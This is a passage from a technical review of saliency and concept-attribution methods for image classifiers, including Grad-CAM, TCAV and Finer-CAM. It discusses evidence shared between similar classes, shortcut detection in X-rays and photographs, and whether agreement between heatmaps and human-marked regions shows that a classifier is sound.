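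In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores closely followed what the networks had learned. The method was also useful for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The network often rated mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that the network gave weight to aneurysms when it scored the mild grade, although aneurysms are a sign of a more severe grade. A heatmap could have marked the right part of the retina without revealing this. However, TCAV doesn't show where a concept is in a picture, and it tests only concepts that somebody has thought of and collected examples for.

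### Evidence that several classes share

ImageNet has several classes of cat, including "tiger cat", "tabby" and "Egyptian cat". Ears and whiskers probably raise the scores for all of them. A map for "tiger cat" shows what raises that score, so it may highlight features that the other cat classes share. Selvaraju and colleagues' cat-and-dog photograph is an easier case because the two animals are in different places.

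Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured how much the maps for two classes overlap. They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and kept those that the network labelled correctly. For each image, they drew one map for the network's first-choice class and one for its second, took the top 5% of pixels in each, and computed the share of these pixels that the maps had in common. Two random sets of this size would share about 5%. A method passed if a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test showed, with a p-value under 0.05, that the median overlap was below 50%. A p-value near 1 means that the overlaps were mostly above 50%.

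The table shows ImageNet results for Grad-CAM and for CASE, the method Williamson and colleagues propose. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network. The last two columns give the average fall in the network's confidence after removing the marked 5%.

| Network | Overlap test, Grad-CAM | Overlap test, CASE | Fall in confidence, Grad-CAM | Fall in confidence, CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | p = 1 | p < 0.0001 | 0.136 | 0.141 |
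| VGG-19 | p = 1 | p < 0.0001 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | p = 0.87 | p < 0.0001 | 0.192 | 0.205 |
| DenseNet-201, last convolutional layer | p < 0.0001 | p < 0.0001 | 0.113 | 0.116 |
| DenseNet-201, final normalisation layer | p = 1 | p < 0.0001 | not tested | not tested |

Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet, and only at one layer. Williamson and colleagues think it passed there because the last convolutional layer has few active feature maps and these are specific to particular classes. This one pass is not very reassuring, because that layer supplies only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that DenseNet-201 passes to its classifier, so a map drawn from it leaves out most of the evidence. Grad-CAM failed at the final normalisation layer, which all 1,920 pass through.

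Williamson and colleagues found that the hottest regions in the maps for different classes usually share more than half their pixels, which is not enough to support their description of the maps as nearly identical. The overlap may also be correct. In a photograph of a single object, the network's second choice is often a lookalike of the first, and the evidence for both may be in the same place. In a ResNet, if the map comes from the last block of layers, its cells add up to the class score, apart from a constant, so overlapping maps do mean that the evidence for both classes came from the same cells. The maps are then accurate, but they don't explain why the network chose one class over the other.

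CASE changes the gradients before drawing the map. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class, averages their gradients, and removes from the target's gradients whatever points in the same direction as that average, leaving what is specific to the target. Because CASE is built to remove shared evidence, its passes on the overlap test are not surprising. Removing the regions it marks lowered confidence in the target about as much as removing the regions Grad-CAM marks, with no significant difference on any of the four networks. This suggests that the regions matter to the target class. The test recorded only the target's confidence, so it doesn't show whether they also separate the target from the classes it is confused with.

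### Explaining a difference between two scores

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, take a more direct route. They argue that Grad-CAM's problem with similar classes lies in what it explains, not in how. Instead of the score for class $c$, they explain the score for $c$ minus a share $\gamma$ of the score for a similar class $d$. Gradients of a difference are differences of gradients, so the weight of feature map $k$ becomes

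$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

and the rest of Grad-CAM stays the same. With $\gamma = 0$, the result is an ordinary Grad-CAM map.

Take an invented network that ends in global average pooling, and a photograph of a husky. One feature map, $M$, responds to the mask-like markings on the face, which both huskies and malamutes have. Another, $E$, responds to blue eyes, which many huskies have and malamutes don't:

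$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad E = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

For "husky", the weights are +1 for $M$ and +0.5 for $E$. For "malamute", they are +1 and −0.5. The raw maps are

$$\text{husky: } \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{malamute: } \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both maps peak at the face markings, in the top middle cell. The cells add up to the class scores, which are 8.5 for "husky" and 5.5 for "malamute", so the husky leads by 3. With $\gamma = 1$, the weights become 0 for the markings and +1 for the eyes:

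$$\gamma = 1: \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \gamma = 0.6: \begin{pmatrix} 2.8 & 1.6 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The map for $\gamma = 1$ accounts for the whole lead of 3, all of which comes from the eyes. With the default of Zhang and colleagues, $\gamma = 0.6$, the peak is still at the eyes, but the markings are visible again because this map equals the pure difference plus 40% of the malamute map. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 is therefore better for seeing only what separates the two breeds.

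Subtracting one finished heatmap from the other would give a different result, because Grad-CAM has already set each heatmap's negative values to 0. In the example, the malamute's −0.5 would have become 0, so the top left cell would get 2.5 instead of 3, omitting the 0.5 of evidence against "malamute". Zhang and colleagues found that maps made by such subtraction were noisy.

Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged but can alter a Grad-CAM map based on a single score. The pure difference ($\gamma = 1$) also avoids this problem, because the added amount cancels out. With $\gamma = 0.6$, 40% of it remains.

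Zhang and colleagues illustrate Finer-CAM with two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala. On a photograph of a grosbeak, the ordinary maps for the two species were almost the same and concentrated on the blue body, while Finer-CAM marked the wings, whose colour differs. Finer-CAM needs no photograph of a grandala because it uses the network's learned weights for that class. For an Andean siskin, a small yellow bird, the ordinary map marked the neck and chest, while Finer-CAM marked the wing, the head or the back, depending on which of three other birds it used for the comparison. There are therefore several correct explanations of why the network chose "siskin", and the reader has to know which other class a map uses for comparison.

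To measure the benefit, Zhang and colleagues covered the top 5% of pixels and subtracted the fall in the most similar class's probability from the fall in the target's. A region that matters equally to both classes scores zero. Finer-CAM, which by default averages the comparisons with three similar classes, scored about a tenth higher than Grad-CAM on two datasets. The score rose from 0.174 to 0.192 on 525 bird species and from 0.055 to 0.060 on car models. Comparing with only the network's second choice raised the bird score to 0.198, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this comes close to optimising the measure itself. Comparing with the fourth choice gave 0.174, no better than Grad-CAM.

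Eshghi and colleagues note that Finer-CAM changes the target of the explanation. It still produces a map of locations, so a marked wing could mean the classifier used the wing's colour, pattern or shape. Zhang and colleagues try to identify the feature with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They draw a second map for a phrase such as "red epaulets" and check whether it marks the same region as the classifier's map. If the maps agree, the named trait is a good candidate, but any other trait in the same region would fit equally well.

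### Doctors and nurses

The best-known case of a Grad-CAM map exposing a shortcut comes from the method's original paper. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures for each word from a popular image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but classified only 82% of the test set correctly. Grad-CAM maps highlighted people's faces and hair, and the network mislabelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors.

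Selvaraju and colleagues then found that 78% of the training pictures of doctors showed men and 93% of those of nurses showed women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. The new network classified 90% of a more balanced test set correctly. In the example pictures, its maps highlighted a nurse's short sleeves and a doctor's white coat and stethoscope.

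The maps showed only that the evidence was around the face and hair. Age, glasses, make-up, a surgical cap or the framing of the portrait would all fit the same red region. The network's use of gender is inferred from its mistakes and from the counts of men and women in the training pictures. A classifier that used only gender would be right 85.5% of the time on pictures with the training proportions (the average of 78% and 93%), but only 50% of the time if both jobs had equal numbers of men and women. If the test set was close to balanced, the network must have used other features as well to score 82%.

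The retraining supports the explanation, because results improved after the mix of men and women changed. But the added pictures may also have brought more variety in clothes and settings, and Selvaraju and colleagues didn't train a comparison network on equally many new pictures with the old proportions of men and women. They also don't state that the 82% and the 90% come from the same test pictures. Error rates for female doctors, male doctors, female nurses and male nurses, before and after retraining, would have tested the gender explanation directly, without any heatmap.

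The maps were still useful, since they prompted someone to count. But this shortcut was easy to notice because it was visible in nearly every picture, occupied a particular part of the image, and matched a familiar stereotype.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the person looking at the maps doesn't know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of dogs. The shortcut was a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and appeared only with one class, such as hands from children before puberty.

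To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the shortcut's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every shortcut and class. They then used structural similarity to compare saliency maps from the two kinds of network, with a rule of thumb that 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but again not Grad-CAM. The table gives the results for the hospital tag in hand X-rays.

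| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, image with tag, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty against normal network, image without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal network, image with tag, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The top row shows that the maps mark the tag if the viewer has an image that contains it. The bottom row shows a false alarm, in which the normal networks didn't use the tag but their maps still resembled a map of it. The false alarm was worse for the dog photographs. With plain gradients, the normal network's maps matched the tag slightly better than the faulty network's did (0.76 against 0.71).

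The middle row represents someone who doesn't know about the tag and has only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this case. That follows for Guided Backpropagation, because its maps from the two networks looked alike. For the other three methods, the similarity was weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did change when the network was faulty. But someone with only one network has no normal network to compare it with, and an unusual map doesn't reveal what is wrong.

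All four methods failed on the blurred background, even when the viewer knew about the blur. Because blur is a property of a region rather than an object in it, a map that highlights the background is equally consistent with a network that uses blur, grass or sky. The parrot's head example has the same ambiguity on a smaller scale.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who hadn't been warned about shortcuts gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. The warning didn't lower the median rating with SmoothGrad maps. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV scores clearly rejected the network, with a median rating of 2.

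Two small experiments used Grad-CAM, with opposite results. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to tell sheep from another animal with the help of a planted red patch. It then mislabelled a sheep in a photograph without the patch. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the cause. The paper found the patch by tracing the mistake back to the training photographs that had influenced it most and marking the important pixels in them.

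The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to rely on a small marker that always appeared in the same spot. Grad-CAM's peak landed on the marker in all the marked test images. In images without the marker, the peak landed on the spot where it would have been 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain gradient map. A peak over an empty spot would puzzle most viewers, so here Grad-CAM could have exposed the problem even in images without the marker. The fixed position probably helped, because a network can learn to treat one spot differently from the rest of the picture. The textbook adds that such tools work "only if you know to check".

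Real shortcuts often change position or appear in only a few images, as *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out, so someone who looks at a handful of maps may never see one. The paper divides every image into meaningful segments, records the average saliency of each segment in a table, and looks for patterns across the table. In its tests, this revealed shortcuts present in only a small share of the images. The approach depends on the shortcut being a segment of its own, as a watermark may be, so it is not suited to a shortcut such as blur.

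### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the maps contain more information about unknown shortcuts than Adebayo and colleagues' measures suggest. They tried those measures on artificial heatmaps for simple shapes. Perfect maps of the shortcut scored 1.000 on similarity to the ideal and pure noise scored 0.965, a difference so small that the measure is hard to interpret. The problem may be less severe for X-rays and photographs, where Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between random images.

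Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human viewer with a second classifier. For each kind of shortcut (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the second classifier on Integrated Gradients heatmaps from 70 networks in each group and tested it on the remaining 60, with new images. It had to decide from one heatmap whether the network was faulty, and guessing would be right half the time.

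| Shortcut | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unrelated images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

"Unrelated images" don't contain the shortcut and belong to classes that never had it in training. Their heatmaps looked normal to a person, but the second classifier was almost always right for the 3D shapes. Learning a shortcut apparently changes how a network processes every picture, and the change leaves traces in the heatmaps.

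This answers the claim that the maps carry no information, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to find an unknown shortcut. The second classifier learned from 140 networks, half of which had the shortcut it later had to detect, so whoever built it had to know the shortcut already. The pictures were also very simple, and nobody in this exchange tested Grad-CAM, whose coarse grid may keep fewer of these traces. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to find ways to make the hidden information usable.

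To check a suspected shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise drawing the map for an image that contains the shortcut and for the class associated with it. In a stronger check that needs no map, they pasted the hospital tag onto X-rays from other classes and counted how many of the networks' predicted labels changed. The same approach can separate features that share a location. For the parrot, one would recolour the plumage, remove the watermark and hide the beak separately, and record which change lowers the score.

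## Whether agreement with human intuition shows that a classifier is right

A map that covers a husky's face is reassuring, because a person would look at the face too. The reassurance rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The map shows what the classifier used.
2. People know which features distinguish the class.
3. A classifier that uses those features will give the right labels.

If all three are true, a map that matches human expectations shows that the classifier is sound. Many people also treat a mismatch as a sign of a fault. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) cite medical-imaging studies that made each argument, and they began their own work with the same assumption.

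The first premise can fail, as it did for the VGG-16 variant whose Grad-CAM maps coloured a strip of the picture that the network couldn't use. Even if the map is perfectly faithful, the conclusion still depends on the other two premises. The argument from a mismatch depends on a separate premise, that a sound classifier would use the same features as a person.

### What people know about distinctive features

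Good evidence for the second premise comes from ClickMe, an online game in which a player selects the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for recognising the object. A neural network then tries to name the object from those parts. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used the players' choices for 196,499 ImageNet photographs. The human map for each photograph records how often players selected each pixel. Players mostly chose animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel. They also agreed with one another. When Fel and colleagues split the players at random into two groups, the rank correlation between the groups' maps averaged 0.66.

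Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, add that the parts people select help people classify a photograph more than merely eye-catching parts do. But these may not be the only useful parts, or the best ones for separating the classes on a particular list. Someone who has never heard of malamutes can select a husky's face without knowing what distinguishes the two breeds. Linsley and colleagues also think that networks' unfamiliar strategies may be valuable in medical image analysis, where no expert may have described the useful signs.

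In many studies, the human region is just a box or outline around the object, not a record of what people use to recognise it. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) points out that a person may need only part of the object, such as a dog's face, or may also need its surroundings, since a hockey puck is hard to recognise without a player or a rink. The instructions can also affect which regions people mark. *AutoSIGHT* (2025) criticises a procedure that made annotators mark five regions in every image, because someone who needed only two would have to add three arbitrary ones.

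### The right features and the wrong label

A thought experiment shows that the third premise is false. If we swap the names of the two outputs of a classifier that labels every husky and malamute correctly, its calculations stay the same. The maps for its chosen output therefore still cover the dogs' faces, but every label is now wrong.

A label also depends on how the network combines features, which a heatmap doesn't show. A network might give too much weight to eye colour, for instance, and label a brown-eyed husky a malamute. The heatmap would cover the eyes, which are a sensible region to use, even though the label was wrong.

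### Measuring overlap

To test the argument on real networks, researchers need a number for how well a map matches a human region. Boggust and colleagues propose three, under the name Shared Interest. Each compares the set of pixels that a person marked, $G$, with the set that the map highlights, $S$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|} \qquad \text{ground truth coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|} \qquad \text{saliency coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

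IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose the human region has 100 pixels, the highlighted region has 80, and they share 60. Together they cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. Ground truth coverage is the share of the human region that the map highlights, which is 60/100 = 0.6. Saliency coverage is the share of the highlighted region that lies inside the human region, which is 60/80 = 0.75.

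The two coverage measures distinguish cases that have the same IoU. If the human region has 100 pixels, a highlighted patch of 10 pixels inside it has an IoU of 0.1, and so does a highlighted region of 1,000 pixels that contains all of it. Saliency coverage is 1 for the patch and 0.1 for the large region, and ground truth coverage is the reverse.

A heatmap can get a high IoU without containing any information about the network. For example, if an object fills 60% of a photograph, a map that highlights the entire photograph gets an IoU of 0.6.

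A heatmap has no sharp edge, so the result also depends on the threshold the tester chooses for counting a cell as highlighted. In the first worked example, the rescaled map had a 1 and a 0.5 in the top row and zeros elsewhere. If a person marked those two cells, a threshold of 0.4 would give an IoU of 1, and a threshold of 0.6 would give 0.5. Boggust and colleagues likewise found that stricter thresholds lower IoU and ground truth coverage and raise saliency coverage.

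The main image examples from Boggust and colleagues use LIME, a method that hides random combinations of image segments and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. In an appendix, they apply the same measures to Grad-CAM and several other methods, using photographs of vehicles. Methods that highlight continuous regions, as Grad-CAM does, often scored higher than methods that highlight scattered pixels. An IoU that is high for LIME may be ordinary for Grad-CAM, so Boggust and colleagues advise comparing scores only within one saliency method and one way of setting the threshold.

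### Eight patterns of overlap and correctness

Boggust and colleagues identify eight patterns by combining the three measures with whether the label is correct. The examples in the table come from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with LIME maps and boxes around the objects. All eight patterns also appeared with Grad-CAM.

| Overlap | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | *Human aligned*: the map covers nearly all of a trailer truck | *Confuser*: the map covers a moped, and the network answers "motor scooter" |
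| High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | *Sufficient subset*: the map covers only a tractor's tyre | *Insufficient subset*: the map covers the faces of two whippets in a shopping cart, and the network answers "whippet" |
| High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | *Context dependent*: the map covers a streetcar and its tracks | *Context confusion*: the map covers a trailer truck and the field beside it, and the network answers "harvester" |
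| Low IoU | *Sufficient context*: the map covers a helmet, and the network answers "snowmobile" | *Distractor*: the map covers a church behind a moped, and the network answers "church" |

If matching maps went with right labels and mismatches with wrong ones, the "confuser" and "sufficient context" cells would be empty.

The moped is a mild counterexample. The network located the vehicle and gave it a name that many people would accept, and Boggust and colleagues blame an ambiguous label. In another case with high overlap, the network classified a truck clearing snow as "pickup", while the official label was "snowplow". High overlap doesn't show whether the network or the label is wrong, so someone has to look at the picture.

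ImageNet's labels are also a problem for other photographs in the same column. The shopping cart does contain whippets, and there is a church behind the moped. Of the four answers counted as wrong, only "harvester" seems to name something absent from the photograph. As with the cat-and-dog photograph, an answer that doesn't match ImageNet's label is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is faulty.

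The snowmobile is harder to judge, because a snowmobile helmet is real evidence of a snowmobile, and the network may also recognise the vehicle when no helmet is in view. Boggust and colleagues say that a network relying on the helmet would not be robust in real life, where people park snowmobiles and carry helmets around. But one heatmap can't show whether the network needs the helmet. Testing it on photographs of snowmobiles without helmets, and of helmets without snowmobiles, would show whether it does.

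Boggust and colleagues also spent half an hour with a dermatologist, reviewing the patterns for a network that classifies pictures of skin lesions as malignant or benign. The network's balanced accuracy, which is its accuracy averaged over the two classes, was 0.822. The human region was the outline of the lesion. In some correctly labelled images, LIME highlighted both the lesion and the skin around it. The dermatologist found these images especially interesting, though a strict reading of the overlap would count them against the network. Cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible edge of a lesion, so the network might have been detecting changes too subtle for a doctor to see.

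In other images the network had used objects or marks that were away from the lesion and appeared only in benign pictures. The dermatologist said, "I would discard the model," after seeing how many such cases there were.

Both kinds of image have highlighted regions outside the outline. The dermatologist could tell them apart only by using medical knowledge, and the first kind remained unresolved because nobody checked whether the surrounding skin had signs of cancer. This was a conversation with one dermatologist about one network, but it still counts against the second premise because the dermatologist thought their own region might be too small.

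### Accuracy and agreement across networks

If agreement with human intuition showed that a classifier is right, networks that agree more with people should tend to be more accurate. In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with human attention, but they used a network that answers questions about pictures, not an object classifier. They compared its maps with records of where people looked to answer the same questions. Over 1,374 pairs of questions and pictures, the rank correlation was 0.136. They found this surprisingly good for a network that had never learned where things are. The correlation is still weak, about half the 0.254 that Grad-CAM reached against occlusion tests of a classifier.

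Fel and colleagues made a much larger comparison, with 84 networks trained on ImageNet. Instead of Grad-CAM, they used plain pixel gradients, which they could compute for every network without adjusting any settings. For each photograph, they computed the rank correlation between the network's map and the ClickMe map. They divided the average by 0.66, the agreement between two groups of players. A score of 100% would mean the network agrees with people as much as people agree with each other.

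The most accurate network, a ConvNeXt, labelled 85.8% of the test photographs correctly but was only 22% aligned with people, which corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.15. BagNet33 had the same alignment but labelled only 63% of the photographs correctly. The best-aligned network, DenseNet-121, reached 38%, and among networks more accurate than it, alignment fell as accuracy rose.

As a control, Fel and colleagues averaged all the ClickMe maps into a single map and scored it as they scored the networks. This map is the same for every photograph, and it is strongest near the centre because most objects are there. Only 42 of the 84 networks agreed with people more than this map did.

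How closely a network's maps matched the regions people consider important also did not predict how similarly it used those regions. Fel and colleagues gave 199 people 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture contained an animal, while showing them between 1% and 100% of the pixels that other people had marked as important. The networks did the same task. Among the ordinarily trained networks, BagNet33's accuracy grew most like people's as more pixels were shown, although its maps were far from the best match.

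One defense of the argument against this evidence is that ImageNet accuracy is a poor measure of soundness. Fel and colleagues themselves consider it plausible that the newest networks owe part of their accuracy to shortcuts in ImageNet. If so, their low alignment could be a correct warning. The comparison can't settle this because it doesn't test the networks on images where those shortcuts fail.

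The other defence is that the maps are at fault, because gradients for single pixels are noisy and may have become noisier in newer networks without any change in the features. Linsley and colleagues used smoothed gradients in a later comparison and still found that alignment rises with accuracy up to a point and then drops steeply, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the best-aligned model was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny changes to the pixels and tends to make its pixel gradients cleaner. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports a link between human-like explanations and a related constraint, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. These scores may therefore partly measure smoothness. The percentages don't apply to Grad-CAM because it takes its gradients at a late layer.

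Agreement with people depends on how a network is trained. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks of the same design on different mixtures of two tasks, labelling images and modelling what images look like in general. Agreement with ClickMe, which records where people find evidence, was best when the modelling task had a weight of 0.3. On another test, which compared the networks' uncertainty about small ambiguous pictures with people's, the best weight was 0.8, so no single mixture matched people best on both tests. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn against treating human alignment as a guarantee of "fairness, safety, or robustness", since a human-like network can repeat human errors.

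High agreement can also hide large differences from human behaviour. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention of four captioning networks with the gaze of 49 people looking at 200 pictures. Some people described the whole scene, and others said what a person in it was paying attention to. The networks learned both tasks. The two that generate text with an LSTM, an older design, reached 81–89% of the agreement between one person and another, while the two that use a transformer reached 47–74%. Yet the LSTM networks spread their attention thinly over the picture and shifted it less between the tasks than people did.

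The percentages in such studies are easy to misread. Two people's gaze maps had a rank correlation of only about 0.25 in that experiment, so 89% means a correlation of about 0.22. On Fel and colleagues' scale, the same correlation would be 34%.

Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), also cited by Christian and colleagues, found that attention in a vision transformer resembled human gaze when the network had learned from unlabeled images, but not when the same design had learned to classify. *AutoSIGHT* reports that Grad-CAM located diseases on chest X-rays better than six other saliency methods, but that all seven did poorly compared with human experts. Such a low score may be due to the network, the map or, for small findings, Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

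### Whether a mismatch reveals a fault

Viviano and colleagues directly tested whether a mismatch between a classifier's map and the region a human would mark shows that the classifier relies on a shortcut. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on data with a planted shortcut, using several methods that discourage a network from relying on anything outside a human-marked region. If relying on the shortcut causes mismatched maps, the networks that perform better when the shortcut no longer predicts the label should also have maps that match the region better.

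They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a network that relies on a shortcut can score lower if the shortcut's correlation with the label is reversed in the test images.

The prediction held for artificial pictures in which the network had to tell one cross from two and a box in one corner revealed the answer. In the test pictures, the box was in the opposite corner, and networks trained the ordinary way had an AUC of 0. Across training methods, networks whose maps moved onto the crosses also did better.

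It did not hold for X-rays. In one task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one hospital. In the other, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients were X-rayed from the same direction. The test data reversed both patterns. The table gives the AUC and the overlap (IoU) between the human region and the regions that mattered most in an occlusion test.

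| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Masked: shuffles the pixels outside the region | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| ActDiff: rewards similar internal values with and without shuffling | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial: makes the two sets of internal values hard to tell apart | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
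| GradMask: penalises gradients outside the region | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR ("right for the right reasons"): another penalty on such gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

For the enlarged hearts, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the AUC and the overlap. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the overlap halved. The overlap also fell when Viviano and colleagues measured it with two kinds of gradient map.

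The results of masked training are an equally serious problem for the argument. Earlier researchers had noticed that networks trained on X-rays from several hospitals often rely on the patient's shoulder, and took this as a warning sign. After masked training, the maps for the enlarged-heart task highlighted the shoulder more than before, but the network did better on the reversed data.

This is probably because these shortcuts aren't confined to one part of the image. The direction of an X-ray changes how the whole picture looks, including the lungs, so a network can pick up the shortcut inside the region that the doctor marked. The heatmap can therefore match that region even when the network relies on the shortcut, or move away from it as the network improves.

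The evidence has limits. The pneumonia overlaps are all tiny, so a fall from 0.08 to 0.04 involves few pixels, and results varied a lot between training runs. For the enlarged hearts, the "human" region was just a circle that excluded the edges of the image. Viviano and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM, and they caution that their samples were small and their shortcuts were strong. They showed only that the link between overlap and performance can disappear.

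A mismatch with intuition can still be a useful reason to check a classifier. Suppose that 20 out of 100 classifiers are faulty, and that maps look odd for 15 of the faulty ones and 40 of the 80 sound ones. Then 15 of the 55 classifiers with odd maps are faulty (27%), compared with 5 of the 45 with sensible maps (11%). Someone with limited time should check the classifiers with odd maps first, even though most of them are sound. In the example of the doctors and nurses, the maps prompted a count that found the bias, and in the skin lesion example, odd maps led to the discovery of the marks in the benign pictures.

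### Training networks to match people

If people mark the right regions, training a network to use those regions might improve it, and several groups have tried this. Their results are easiest to judge by looking separately at how well the heatmaps match the regions people marked, how accurate the network is on ordinary test images, and how well it performs when a shortcut stops working or someone tampers with the image.

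Fel and colleagues trained networks both to give the right label and to bring their gradient maps close to the ClickMe maps at several resolutions, a method they call the neural harmonizer. For a vision transformer, alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy on ImageNet by 4%. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 improved similarly. EfficientNet-B0 became much better aligned but hardly more accurate.

The harmonised networks also came closer to people in the speeded animal task, which was not part of their training, and this suggests that the training changed more than just the maps. Part of the gain in accuracy might come from the training schedule. Fel and colleagues checked that the schedule alone gave no advantage for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but they don't report the same check for the transformer, which benefited most.

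Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, apply the idea to Grad-CAM itself. Their human regions are segmentation masks, which outline the object pixel by pixel. During training, they compute the average value of the Grad-CAM map inside the mask, $\alpha$, and outside it, $\beta$, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,(\beta - \alpha)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the extra term. They trained six kinds of network on breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. Average accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations, though not always by a statistically significant amount. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 12 percentage points.

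In another comparison, which separates overlap from accuracy, they trained the same networks with regions picked out automatically by CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The table shows the results for the pet photographs, in per cent.

| Network | Overlap, masks | Overlap, CLIP | Accuracy, masks | Accuracy, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.1 | 2.5 | 77.8 | 73.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 71.3 | 3.8 | 80.6 | 75.5 |
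| EfficientNet | 71.3 | 4.4 | 85.4 | 85.7 |
| ViT | 80.2 | 3.2 | 85.5 | 85.9 |
| Swin | 73.2 | 5.1 | 90.6 | 91.5 |
| MaxViT | 74.0 | 4.8 | 94.1 | 94.3 |

The overlap is at least 14 times as high with masks, but four of the six networks were slightly more accurate with the CLIP regions. Over all three datasets, each kind of training was more accurate about equally often. Hundal and colleagues conclude that their method mainly improves the maps rather than the labels. In a set of shooting games, they likewise found that the maps of game-playing networks fitted the masks significantly better, but the rise in the networks' scores was not significant.

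The method also made the maps look more faithful, as they scored much better on deletion and insertion tests than maps from the CLIP-guided training. Some of this improvement would happen even if they were no more faithful, because the new maps cover the object and almost any classifier loses confidence when the object disappears.

Besides marking the same regions as people, a network can match their judgements of which pictures are similar. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) cites work that trained networks to do this. The training helped with finding related images but may hurt classification.

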